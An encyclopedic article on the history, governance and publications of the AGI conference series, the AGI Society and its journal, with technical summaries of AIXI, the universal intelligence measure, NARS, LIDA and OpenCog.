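# The AGI Conferences, the AGI Society and the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence

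## How a small group organised the first conference

The AGI conferences are annual research meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machine intelligence that is not confined to a fixed set of tasks. The series began with AGI-08 in Memphis, Tennessee, in March 2008, and later meetings are also named for their years. The AGI Society, a US non-profit that dates from 2011, runs the conferences and owns the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, an open-access, peer-reviewed journal that first appeared in 2009. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran small AI software companies, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, did much of the organising. A 2006 workshop under the AGI name drew about 40 people. By 2026 the largest AI companies were using the group's name for their own goal.

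### The field and its names

Artificial intelligence began in the 1950s as an attempt to build thinking machines. Several ambitious general-purpose projects failed, and in the 1970s and 1980s most researchers turned to specific problems and solutions tailored to them (Wang, 2007). Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence*, a web page he last revised in February 2026, gives the history as the AGI community sees it, in which AI broke up into loosely related subfields with no common foundation.

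Members of that community call specialised work, such as chess programs and systems for medical diagnosis, "narrow AI". By "mainstream AI" they mean the research that appears at the large general AI and machine-learning conferences, a phrase that implies a contrast with their own work. AGI is their term for AI's original goal, and they added the G to distinguish it from everything else that had come to be called AI. In a 2007 chapter that Wang still quotes, he and Goertzel wrote that an AGI system has the potential to solve any problem in any domain if it gets the right experience, which does not mean that it can solve every problem. Beyond that, the members have never agreed on an exact definition.

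The two rival names were "strong AI" and "human-level AI". The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI", but Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, gives two reasons for avoiding it. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed a needless insult to people such as the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue. The phrase also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis, which he rejected, that a machine running the right program really has a mind. "Human-level AI" was the usual term at workshops within mainstream conferences. Goertzel (2007) thought that it set the goal too low, since humans may not be very intelligent compared with all possible minds. He also found it vague because, although one can say what a human-like machine would be, it is hard to say when a radically non-human intelligence has reached a human "level".

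The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is by someone outside this group. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could do the work of a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. He argued that AGI and self-replicating machines would change warfare far more than Pentagon planners expected.

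Goertzel's group came up with the same term independently, around 2002. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, his colleague in the software business, were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but preferred it to the alternatives. It kept the familiar "AI", and it echoed the *g* factor, the general mental ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. All of this is Goertzel's own recollection, and his dates are not exact. He puts the book in 2005, a year too early.

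In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Musser describes AGI as the banner of an iconoclastic community during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when interest in the field was low. Goertzel remembers the same mood, and told Musser that anyone who talked of real thinking machines seemed "a nutcase", but the chronology above shows that the community adopted the AGI banner later.

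### The book and the 2006 workshop

Work on Goertzel and Pennachin's collection *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006) began in 2001, by Wang's account, and its contributors wrote most of it in 2002 and 2003, but Springer did not publish it until 30 November 2006. The editors said they wanted to fill a gap and "christen" a body of research that had a low profile and no name. In their view, this research was distinct because its authors meant to engineer general intelligence in the short term. For support they quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who had complained in an interview that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

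Its twelve chapters run to about 500 pages. Some are mathematical. Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out what an ideally intelligent agent would do if it had almost unlimited computing power. Others discuss the nature of intelligence or describe systems at an early stage, including Wang's NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), which he designed to reason with insufficient knowledge and resources, and Novamente, whose chief architects were the book's two editors.

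The group had already met by the time the book appeared. Bruce Klein was president of Novamente LLC, the company behind the system, and also directed a non-profit, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI). He and Goertzel organised an AGIRI workshop on 20 and 21 May 2006 in North Bethesda, Maryland, just outside Washington. In his preface to the proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Wang, 2007), Goertzel gives Klein "the lion's share of thanks" and credits Wang with helping to put together the scientific programme.

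A few months afterwards, Goertzel described the workshop as probably "the first large scale collision between academic AI guys and radical futurists". The researchers from universities and industry included Stan Franklin, a professor of computer science at the University of Memphis, and Sam Adams of IBM, who led a project to simulate a mind on a computer. The futurists included Eliezer Yudkowsky, an advocate of "Friendly" AI, and Hugo de Garis, who evolved neural circuits directly in hardware in the hope of building artificial brains. Goertzel was struck by how small the gap between the two groups was. He thought many of the academics were more interested in superhuman AI than they liked to admit among their colleagues. He may well have been right about those who attended, but academics who accept an invitation to such a workshop are hardly representative of their profession.

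LaBlogga (2006) was less flattering in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, a blog post from the second day of the workshop that also covers the Singularity Summit, a futurist meeting at Stanford the week before. LaBlogga thought both events were important but saw individuals thinking in silos, with almost no collaboration and no common vocabulary (a fault that was worse among the singularity speakers), and theorists biased against action. LaBlogga recommended a technology roadmap and regular meetings with set problem areas, like those of an engineering society's technical committees.

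The workshop's participants had begun to develop a common vocabulary. Franklin suggested in his talk that LIDA, his cognitive architecture, could serve as a framework for comparing other people's designs. (A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind that specifies how memory, learning, reasoning and action work together.) Goertzel turned the suggestion into a list of questions that could be asked about any AGI design. He, Franklin, Wang and Alexei Samsonovich each answered them for their own systems, and *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* prints the answers side by side. A common vocabulary was still a long way off, as the same volume's survey of some 70 definitions of intelligence suggests.

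In the introduction, Wang and Goertzel replied to eight common objections. Some critics held that AGI is impossible or that general intelligence does not exist. Others thought the work premature, fruitless, hype or dangerous. The last two objections were that special-purpose systems do better and that existing AI research already includes AGI. These bore most directly on whether the subject needed its own meetings. The workshop closed with two panel discussions, one on how to make AGI responsible and the other on the bottlenecks and how soon AGI might come. The proceedings print the second as *Panel Discussion* (Franklin, de Garis and colleagues, 2006).

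### Assembling AGI-08

The organisers thought the time was right for a larger meeting. Wang dates a revival of interest in general-purpose systems, both inside and outside mainstream AI, to roughly 2004 to 2007. Nick Cassimatis, for example, edited an issue of *AI Magazine* on human-level intelligence, and there had been several small meetings and special conference tracks.

On 26 April 2007 the call for papers went out to both academics and futurists. Mary-Anne Williams (2007), in *CFP*, sent it to PlanetKR, a mailing list for academics who study how to represent knowledge so that a computer can reason with it. She was a professor at the University of Technology, Sydney, and a member of the programme committee. Goertzel (2007), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, posted the same text to SL4, a futurist list, with a covering note. He hoped for "an historic occasion" that would help to make AGI a coherent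 field of research. He wrote that the conference would be mainly technical, and larger and more formal than the workshop, but open to anyone interested. He suggested that readers at universities print the colour brochure and put it up where colleagues would see it.

The call for papers was open to every technique, including ones "the conference organizers have never heard of". The organisers most wanted papers on concrete projects that rested on a coherent theory of intelligence as a whole, had an engineering plan for putting that theory into a computer, and had already produced some practical or theoretical result. They would also take purely theoretical work and projects at an earlier stage, provided the link to AGI was recognisable. Authors could submit a full paper of 12 pages or a position statement of five. Anonymous reviewers would judge quality, but the choice between a talk and a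 poster would depend partly on how close a paper was to the community's core interests.

Franklin chaired the conference and his university hosted it, which gave the meeting an academic base that AGIRI could not have supplied. The organising committee had six members: Franklin, Sidney D'Mello and Lee McCauley from Memphis, Goertzel and Klein from Novamente, and Wang from Temple. Goertzel and Wang co-chaired the programme committee.

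In September Klein circulated a second call, signed by Franklin, which moved the deadline from 30 September to 15 October. *CFP* (Klein, 2007) also announced the cooperation of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society for AI, which the April text had not mentioned. It listed AAAI as a sponsor, along with AGIRI, the University of Memphis, its FedEx Institute of Technology, the Institute for Intelligent Systems, and "Atlantis Blue & Novamente". Klein himself ran two of the sponsoring organisations.

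The programme committee had 40 members, many of them well known in AI or cognitive science. They included Hutter, Schmidhuber, Aaron Sloman of Birmingham, Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon and Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, a long-running effort to write down common-sense knowledge for machines. In the proceedings, the editors thanked 28 referees, 26 of them from the committee. Hutter and Schmidhuber were among those thanked, but Lenat, Sloman and Lebiere were not. Seven of the 28 also had papers in the volume, which is not unusual in a small field.

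### Memphis, March 2008

The conference ran from 1 to 3 March 2008 at the FedEx Institute. *Taking A.I. To The Next Level* (2008), a blog's copy of the publicity text, gives the attendance as 100 AI researchers, most of them PhD scientists from university and corporate laboratories. That is a promoter's round number, but if it is roughly right, the meeting was more than twice the size of the 2006 workshop.

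The published volume, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (Wang, Goertzel and Franklin, 2008), contains 49 papers: 32 full papers, nine position statements and eight workshop papers. The AGI-08 website lists 50 under the heading "49 Accepted". The extra item is a ninth workshop paper, by Natasha Vita-More, which the volume does not include. Goertzel wrote or co-wrote five of the 49.

Goertzel opened the meeting with a review of past and present AGI research. Seven topical sessions followed, each ending in a panel. They covered AGI in general, system architectures, language, reasoning, learning, agents in virtual worlds, and neural networks and brain modelling. The programme also included a poster session and two further panels without papers. Franklin chaired the first, "Catalyzing the Coming AGI Renaissance", and Goertzel chaired the second, on future directions.

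Some of the speakers had long-established academic careers. John Laird of the University of Michigan presented extensions to Soar, one of the oldest cognitive architectures, and John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, presented his own architecture, OSCAR. Both sat on the architecture panel, and Laird also joined the panel on future directions. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin co-wrote a paper for the conference on transfer learning, which is reusing what a system has learned in one task for another. The AGI-08 programme lists his co-author Matthew Taylor on the learning panel, however, and Stone may not have attended.

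Others, including Goertzel, were based outside universities. J. Storrs Hall of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had a design for a self-building cognitive architecture and chaired the learning session. Stephen Reed spoke about Texai, his natural-language project, but the proceedings contain no paper on it. Jonathan Connell, an IBM researcher, compared four paths to AI.

The organisers held a separate workshop on social and ethical questions after the main conference. Futurist meetings had discussed such questions for years, but the organisers thought those discussions sometimes overlooked the technical details. They wanted the AGI-08 workshop to start from the state of knowledge represented in the conference papers. The ten talks covered varied subjects. De Garis predicted a bitter conflict over whether humanity should build "godlike" machines, and Bill Hibbard spoke on open-source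 AI. David Hart and Goertzel introduced OpenCog, a software framework, in a talk that would have fitted equally well in the main programme. Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives", on the goals that advanced AI systems would tend to share. The workshop papers were published in the same volume as the technical ones.

In their preface to that volume, Wang, Goertzel and Franklin wrote that the response had been stronger than they expected. They defended printing position papers alongside finished theories and working systems because they thought researchers on such a difficult problem should exchange ideas at every stage of maturity. They also hoped that such meetings would help to "catalyze the self-organization of a vital AGI research community". In the first call for papers, the organisers had already promised a discussion in Memphis of a new organisation to promote and coordinate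 the research, but the AGI Society was not formed until three years later.

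## How the conference, the society and the journal run

### The conference

Anyone can submit a paper to an AGI conference through EasyChair, a web service for managing conference papers and reviews. For AGI-26, at San Francisco State University in July 2026, the organisers asked for original work that was not under consideration elsewhere, in one of two formats. A full paper presents new results or sets out new ideas rigorously. A "short technical communication" of up to four pages can be a position paper, a preliminary result or a report on the authors' recently published work. AGI Society's *Call for Papers*, on the conference website, limits full papers to 10 pages and gives a deadline of 13 April, but AGI Society's *AGI-26* (2026), the notice on EasyChair, allows 15 pages and gives a deadline of 20 April, so the organisers may have relaxed both rules. Authors can revise as often as they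 like until the deadline, but not while reviewers have the paper.

The organisers accept different interpretations of "AGI" and ask only that a paper not be confined to specific problems. Their list of topics ranges from robotics to the philosophy of AI. In 2026 they were especially interested in hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, predictive coding (a theory from neuroscience in which the brain learns by predicting its own inputs) and "practical proto-AGI systems". People who want to run a workshop or tutorial send a proposal of up to two pages, with a paragraph on how their work relates to AGI.

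Accepted papers appear in a book of proceedings, published by IOS Press for AGI-08, Atlantis Press for the next two conferences, and Springer since AGI-11. The proceedings had grown to two volumes by AGI-25, according to *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp.

The table gives figures for selected years. A dash means that no reliable number is available.

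| Conference | Place | Submissions | Accepted | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-08 | Memphis | – | 32 full, 9 position papers | about 100 |
| AGI-09 | Arlington, Virginia | 67 | 33 full, 13 position papers | – |
| AGI-11 | Google, Mountain View | – | – | more than 200 |
| AGI-19 | Shenzhen | 30 | 16 full, 5 poster papers | – |
| AGI-23 | Stockholm | 72 | 35 full, 1 short paper | – |
| AGI-24 | Seattle | 55 | 25 papers | – |
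| AGI-25 | Reykjavik | 179 | 72 full papers | – |

The conference did not grow steadily. Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, reported a substantial rise in submissions over the first year. Ten years later there were fewer than half as many, according to Springer's description of the AGI-19 volume. AGI-19 was held in Shenzhen, a long way to travel for many regular participants, and one year of low submissions does not establish a decline. The big jump came between AGI-24 and AGI-25, when submissions more than tripled, most likely because "AGI" had become a household term by then.

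Selection has become somewhat stricter. Reviewers at AGI-09 accepted 49% of submissions as full papers, and position papers brought the total to 69%. The total was 70% at AGI-19, including posters. It fell to 50% at AGI-23, 45% at AGI-24 and 40% at AGI-25, the last calculated from figures in Springer's description of the proceedings. Acceptance rates are a poor measure of quality, though, because they depend on who submits as well as on how demanding the reviewers are.

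Attendance is harder to establish. The figure of 200 people for AGI-11, held at Google in 2011, comes from a magazine article by Goertzel, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published*. He called it the largest AGI conference so far. The organisers' publicity for AGI Conference (2025) put annual attendance at over 500, including people watching online, and the AGI Conference website repeated the same sentence for 2026. It reads more like standing publicity than a count, and it isn't comparable with the 2011 figure. The 2026 website gives no separate figures for that year's submissions or attendance.

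### The AGI Society

The Society is registered in Delaware. Its first board of directors took office in September 2011, shortly after the Society was formed, so at least the first three conferences took place without the Society. Its publicity makes it sound older. The Society's brochure *The AGI Conference Series* (2026) carries the line "Promoting the Study of AGI since 2006", and the conference website credits the Society with hosting the series since 2008.

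The AGI Society's *Governance* lists that board's eight members and their offices. Goertzel was chair and also headed the steering committee of the conference series. Wang was vice chair and chief editor of the journal. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, was secretary, and Matt Iklé, a mathematician, was treasurer. The other directors were Itamar Arel, Marcus Hutter, Moshe Looks and Kristinn Thórisson.

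Under the Society's constitution, senior members elect the board. Regular membership is open to anyone interested in AGI but carries no vote. According to the AGI Society's *Membership*, people qualify for senior membership by presenting a paper at an AGI conference, publishing in the journal or serving on a conference programme committee. The Society's membership committee can also invite people or approve their applications. Senior members also get access to a private network for research discussions. As in many learned societies, this arrangement gives control to people who do the research, but it also means that the voters are largely people the conference and the journal have already accepted.

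In fifteen years, the members' right to vote has produced hardly any turnover on the board. AGI Society's *Leadership & Board* shows that by September 2026 the board was down to six directors, all of them from the 2011 list. Goertzel, Wang and Iklé still held the same offices, while Arel and Looks had left and had not been replaced. Perhaps the members are content, or perhaps few people want the work.

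Goertzel has been the most prominent of the six. He co-edited the AGI-09 proceedings, chaired the board and the steering committee from 2011, and gave keynotes in 2024 and 2025. His businesses have been close to the conference throughout. Novamente was a sponsor of AGI-08, and in recent years SingularityNET has taken its place. Goertzel is chief executive of SingularityNET, a network for trading AI services over a blockchain. Authors with questions about AGI-26 had to write to a SingularityNET address. The company's "Chief AGI Officer", Alexey Potapov, gave a keynote in 2024, and one of its researchers, Faezeh Habibi, gave one in 2025. Anton Kolonin, whose affiliation is given as "Aigents/SingularityNET" in an AGI Conference workshop listing, co-edited the AGI-25 proceedings.

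The funding is less clear. The AGI Society asks for donations, including in Bitcoin, Ethereum and Cardano, and promises to spend them all on its stated goals. These include the conferences and the journal, which the appeal calls the "Journal of Artificial General Research". The conference also has sponsors, a co-organiser, a host institution and media partners. The Society gives no amounts in its appeals, so it is impossible to tell how much SingularityNET contributes. SingularityNET's administrative help may matter as much as any money, since the Society has no large staff to handle routine work such as email.

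Other directors hold several posts at once. Iklé, the treasurer, co-edited the AGI-25 proceedings and then chaired AGI-26, according to Catenaa's *AGI Conference to Convene Researchers in San Francisco* (2026). Thórisson is a professor at Reykjavik University, which hosted AGI-25, and he gave a keynote at that conference. The overlap is most awkward in the prizes. The 2024 conference gave four awards, worth $3,500 in all (AGI Conference, 2024). The Kurzweil Prize for best AGI paper went to Arash Sheikhlar and Thórisson, for work on how a system can use analogy to generalise what it knows about causes. The AGI Society's own prize went to Thórisson and two other co-authors. Sheikhlar and Thórisson were also two of the three editors of that year's proceedings. Outsiders have less reason to trust a prize when its winners edited the conference's proceedings, though the winning papers may well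 have been the best.

There are some signs that new people are taking on roles below the board. Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University won the student prize in 2024, and a year later he was a keynote speaker and an editor of the proceedings. The conference could probably now replace any one of its technical organisers, but it would have more trouble replacing Goertzel, who is its public face and whose company handles the correspondence.

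The AGI Society has recently widened its aims. Its older statement of purpose had five parts: cooperation among researchers, the study and design of AGI systems, conferences, publications, and publicity. Its website, redesigned in 2026, gives its mission as "Navigate society through the transition to AGI". The Society wants local chapters where people from computer science, economics, philosophy, labour and government meet regularly, and it promises evaluations and reports. The same six directors are in charge of this work, which is a much larger job than running a yearly conference.

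### The journal

Wang has edited the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence (JAGI) since at least 2011. The journal's stated aim is to publish research towards general-purpose "thinking machines", and it puts long-term potential ahead of immediate applications. An author can write about one detail of a system, but must explain how it relates to intelligence as a whole and whether the technique would extend to other problems and to larger ones. The journal invites symbolic, neural, statistical, evolutionary and robotic approaches, and combinations of them, without favouring any, on the ground that the field is still at an early stage.

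The journal reports a rejection rate of "more than 30%", which means it accepts less than 70% of submissions. That upper limit is higher than the share the conference accepted in 2025, but the journal's actual acceptance rate could be lower. The two rates are also hard to compare because journals often let authors revise papers that a conference would reject.

The more pressing problem is how little the journal publishes. It is supposed to publish two issues a year, but in April 2026 its main page listed three articles from 2021, one from 2022, two from 2023 and nothing later. The page omitted an issue published in November 2025, but the journal did skip 2024, since volume 14 belongs to 2023 and the next is Journal of Artificial General Intelligence's *Volume 15 (2025)* (2025).

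The 2025 issue was a special issue on cognitive architectures, and the bibliography site researchr lists two items in it. *Special Issue on the Exploration of Cognitive Architectures Editorial* (Lebiere, 2025) is a two-page editorial that the journal received on 20 November, accepted the next day and published on the 26th. *In Search of Insight* (Rosenbloom, 2025) is a 59-page memoir by Paul Rosenbloom, who worked on the cognitive architectures Soar and Sigma and came to see his whole career, including his thinking about how academic disciplines fit together, as an exploration of architectures. The memoir was thus the journal's only full-length piece in two years in which the conference accepted 97 papers. The publisher has since added *Volume 16 (2026)* (Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, 2026), with an issue dated May 2026, so the journal is still active, but researchers in this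 field evidently publish most of their work at the conference or elsewhere.

### A debate about the definition of intelligence

The journal attracted its most distinguished group of contributors when it printed a debate about an article by its own editor. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) argued that researchers' definitions steer their research, so the choice of definition matters. He said a working definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. After comparing the leading definitions by these criteria, he offered his own, which defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

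The second half of the phrase is the more important one, and in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang breaks it down into three requirements on the system. Its hardware is finite, which limits its storage and processing speed. It has to work in real time, because a new goal may turn up at any moment with its own deadline. And it must be open to any input from the environment, including things its designers never foresaw. A program that sorts a list has all the knowledge it needs and a method that always finishes, so it needs no intelligence in Wang's sense. A chess program that followed a fixed procedure and learned nothing from its games would not qualify either, however well it played. Wang's reasoning system, NARS, is his attempt to build a machine that meets the definition.

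The commentaries appeared in early 2020 in a special issue edited by Dagmar Monett, Colin Lewis and Thórisson. The contributors included François Chollet, John Laird, Richard Sutton, Tomáš Mikolov, Roger Schank and Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. The journal's *Volume 11 (2020)* lists the whole exchange, including Wang's reply, as a single article under 25 names, so counting articles understates how much the journal published that year.

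Crosby and Shevlin (2020), of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, accepted much of the definition but wanted success at tasks to play a slightly larger part. They argued that this would bring the definition closer to how people talk about intelligence in animals and human experts. The point has some force, because people judge a surgeon or a chess master largely by results, and they wouldn't call a crow clever for constantly changing its behaviour if it never got at the food.

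Wang's account of the restriction contains an answer. He wants to describe a system in a realistic situation, where it cannot know in advance which goals will arise or how much time it will have. Success at a chosen set of tasks reflects the system's hardware and what it has already learned, as well as its capacity to adapt. A newborn child can do almost nothing that a pocket calculator can, but only the child can learn. This is a good reason not to equate intelligence with a test score, but it does not settle the objection. To tell adaptation from mere change, an observer must at some point check whether the system is getting better at reaching its goals, which means measuring success. Crosby and Shevlin asked only for a slightly larger role for success, so the two sides may not disagree by much.

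Peter Stone, the Texas computer scientist who had co-written a paper for AGI-08, praised the article as thoughtful but wanted a broader definition (*A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, 2020). He observed that the article argued for one particular definition together with an associated research project, NARS. A definition drawn so tightly around one approach risks leaving out much of what nearly everyone in the field calls AI.

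Wang argues against a broad definition in a technical report that shares the 2019 article's title. He says that a definition gives a field its objective, and that the existing definitions each have some value but are not equivalent, and some are incompatible. If he is right, a definition broad enough to cover them all would give researchers no common goal, and they would go on judging one another's work by the wrong standards. Wang's demand for a sharp boundary also counts against a broad definition. But he also wants a definition to stay close to common usage, and on that point Stone has the better argument, since people in 2019 used "AI" for plenty of systems that stopped learning once their builders had finished training them. Wang's definition works better as a statement of what he thinks researchers ought to build than as an account of what "AI" means.

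The exchange did not settle the question, and conference authors still write about it. The second volume of the AGI-25 proceedings, listed in dblp's *18th AGI 2025*, opens with Kei-Sing Ng's "On the Definition of Intelligence". The third paper, by James Oswald, Thomas Ferguson and Selmer Bringsjord, discusses the "Arrowian impossibility" of measuring machine intelligence. The phrase refers to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

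## What the community researched and published

The people who came to the AGI conferences agreed that researchers should treat intelligence as a whole, but they agreed on little else. Goertzel's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), published in the community's journal, sorts their designs into four kinds. Symbolic systems apply rules to explicit statements. In emergentist systems, such as neural networks, abstract thought is supposed to arise from the interaction of many simple units. Hybrid systems combine these approaches, and universalist systems are attempts to scale a mathematically ideal agent down to something a computer can run. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2006 book, had used eight categories.

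Both schemes classify systems mainly by technique, so they do not show that researchers disagree about what "general" means. Wang illustrates this disagreement by comparing his own NARS with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Generality in AIXI means being able to solve every computable problem, while in NARS it means being able to try any problem that the system can represent. The builders of cognitive architectures mostly took the human mind as their model and wanted one system with all its main faculties.

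### Universal AI

AIXI is a rule for choosing actions in an unknown world. At each step the agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. AIXI treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis about the agent's environment, and it gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. After each observation it uses Bayes's rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted well and lower the others. It then calculates the reward each course of action would bring, averaged over all the hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best course.

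The agent needs no separate instruction to explore. Its calculation already favours pulling an unfamiliar lever if doing so would probably reveal something that leads to more reward later. It stops experimenting once it is sure enough about its environment.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the same idea into a measure. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for an agent's score is:

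Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which they describe as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

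Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment, chess, and fails in almost all others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher, though it would play chess very badly. AIXI, from which Legg and Hutter derived the measure, gets the highest possible score. They were unsure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses, so they thought a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

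Nobody can compute the score, because being certain of K(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program, but some programs run for ever and there is no general method for telling which ones will stop. AIXI has the same problem, and even if K were known, it would have to examine an impossible number of futures. Legg and Hutter replied by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, and in practice they check for as many regularities as they can. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) addressed the problem of building a practical test, which they agreed was "not straightforward".

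The weighting is a more serious weakness than the lack of a test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the weights' basis in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The weights also depend on the reference computer. Switching to another one changes program lengths by at most a constant, but a difference of ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

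A bad choice of starting probabilities can make AIXI perform very badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of the "dogmatic prior", which Jan Leike and Hutter described in 2015. The agent starts out almost certain that it will never get any reward again if it departs from some arbitrary pattern of behaviour. As long as that pattern yields worthwhile reward, the agent never departs from it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. AIXI is therefore optimal only on average, under the probabilities someone chose for it.

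At AGI-08, Sergey Pankov presented "A Computational Approximation to the AIXI Model". He replaced the full set of programs with a random sample in which shorter programs were more likely to appear. He wanted an agent that could handle real data and plan over very different time scales with limited computing power.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) made the idea work on small problems by drastically narrowing the hypotheses. Its agent predicted each bit of its input from a limited number of recent bits, using a weighted mixture of simple models, and planned by randomly simulating possible futures. In eight small domains, including mazes, tic-tac-toe and a three-card version of poker, it matched or beat the two rival algorithms tested against it. With enough experience it came close to optimal play, though this took five million cycles of interaction in the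 poker game.

Veness and colleagues also gave the agent a version of Pacman in which it could see only the adjoining walls and a few clues about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. They wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real-world images or sound. Most machines outside games have to handle such input, so the approximation had lost much of the generality that made AIXI attractive.

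Work on the theory continues. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an agent that predicts its future reward directly, without modelling its environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Matija Franklin and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, still describes practical algorithms that scale as "elusive". It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't show how to build a modern engine. The report suggests a possible link to current practice, because training a huge model to predict text can be viewed as a limited approximation of AIXI's ideal predictor. By the report's own account this argument is incomplete, and it is also an interpretation made after the fact. The theory may help explain why large predictors are so versatile, but that doesn't mean engineers learned how to build them from it.

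### NARS

Wang designed NARS around his definition of intelligence, which already appeared in his dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995). "Non-axiomatic" means the system can revise any of its beliefs about the world. It stores them as sentences with a subject and a predicate, such as "swans are birds", and evaluates their truth based on its own experience.

Each belief has two numbers, a frequency and a confidence. The frequency is w+/w, where w is the amount of evidence the system has and w+ is the part in favour. *NARS as an AGI* defines the confidence as w/(w + k), where k is a fixed amount of future evidence to compare with the evidence so far. The table uses k = 1.

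| Evidence so far | Frequency | Confidence | Frequency after one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 confirmations in 4 cases | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30 confirmations in 40 cases | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The last column shows why NARS needs both numbers. A system that stored only 0.75 could not determine how much to change that number when a new case counted against the belief. Wang (2011) argued in the journal that any system open to new evidence needs at least two numbers for each belief.

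Confidence never reaches 1, since more evidence could always arrive. Wang explains that high confidence means a belief will be less sensitive to new evidence, not that it is closer to reality. A system that has observed a thousand swans in one park will be very confident about swans, even if the swans there are unusual.

NARS also uses these numbers to draw conclusions that are invalid in classical logic. From "swans are birds" and "swans swim", it can infer that birds swim. One kind of bird supplies at most one piece of evidence, so with k = 1 the conclusion's confidence is at most 0.5. More examples of swimming birds, such as penguins, can strengthen the conclusion, but birds that don't swim, such as ostriches, count against it.

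Unlike AIXI, NARS runs on an ordinary computer, but Wang gives up any guarantee that it will find the best answer, or even a good one. He reports that critics find AIXI unrealistic and NARS vague, and both complaints seem fair. NARS meets its standard of generality rather easily, because it only has to be able to *try* every problem it can represent, so an outsider needs other evidence that the design is promising.

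### Cognitive architectures

Stan Franklin based his architecture, LIDA, on global workspace theory, a psychological theory proposed by Bernard Baars. It holds that the mind contains many specialised processes working in parallel, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for attention and becomes available to all of them. LIDA implements this as a cycle that repeats several times a second.

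Suppose a LIDA robot is crossing a room and a ball rolls towards it. The cycle begins when the system picks out features such as roundness and movement and recognises a ball. This percept enters a working memory and calls up related memories, perhaps of tripping over a ball the day before. Small programs called codelets combine the percept and the memories into a model of the current situation. Other codelets each search for something in particular, such as danger, and submit the relevant parts of the model. These candidates compete, and the system broadcasts the strongest to all its other parts. The broadcast brings up actions that might suit the situation, such as stopping or stepping aside, and the system chooses one and carries it out. It also learns from what it broadcast. Longer deliberation takes many cycles.

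Franklin's group had a working system as well as a theory. IDA, LIDA's predecessor, corresponded with US Navy sailors by email to find them new postings. This was a real but specialised task, and it gave little evidence that the fuller LIDA architecture would be general. At AGI-08, David Friedlander and Franklin proposed extending LIDA to represent what other minds are thinking.

Goertzel's OpenCog drew less on any one psychological theory. Its components share a memory, a large network whose nodes and links carry weights for truth and importance. One component reasons over the network with a probabilistic logic called PLN, another evolves small programs to perform tasks, and a third allocates the system's limited attention using a scheme modelled on an economy. Like NARS, PLN gives each statement both a strength and a confidence. According to *PLN and NARS* (2024), the two logics can reach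 similar conclusions when a system is very unsure how common its terms are. When the system is more certain, PLN becomes strongly Bayesian and their conclusions diverge.

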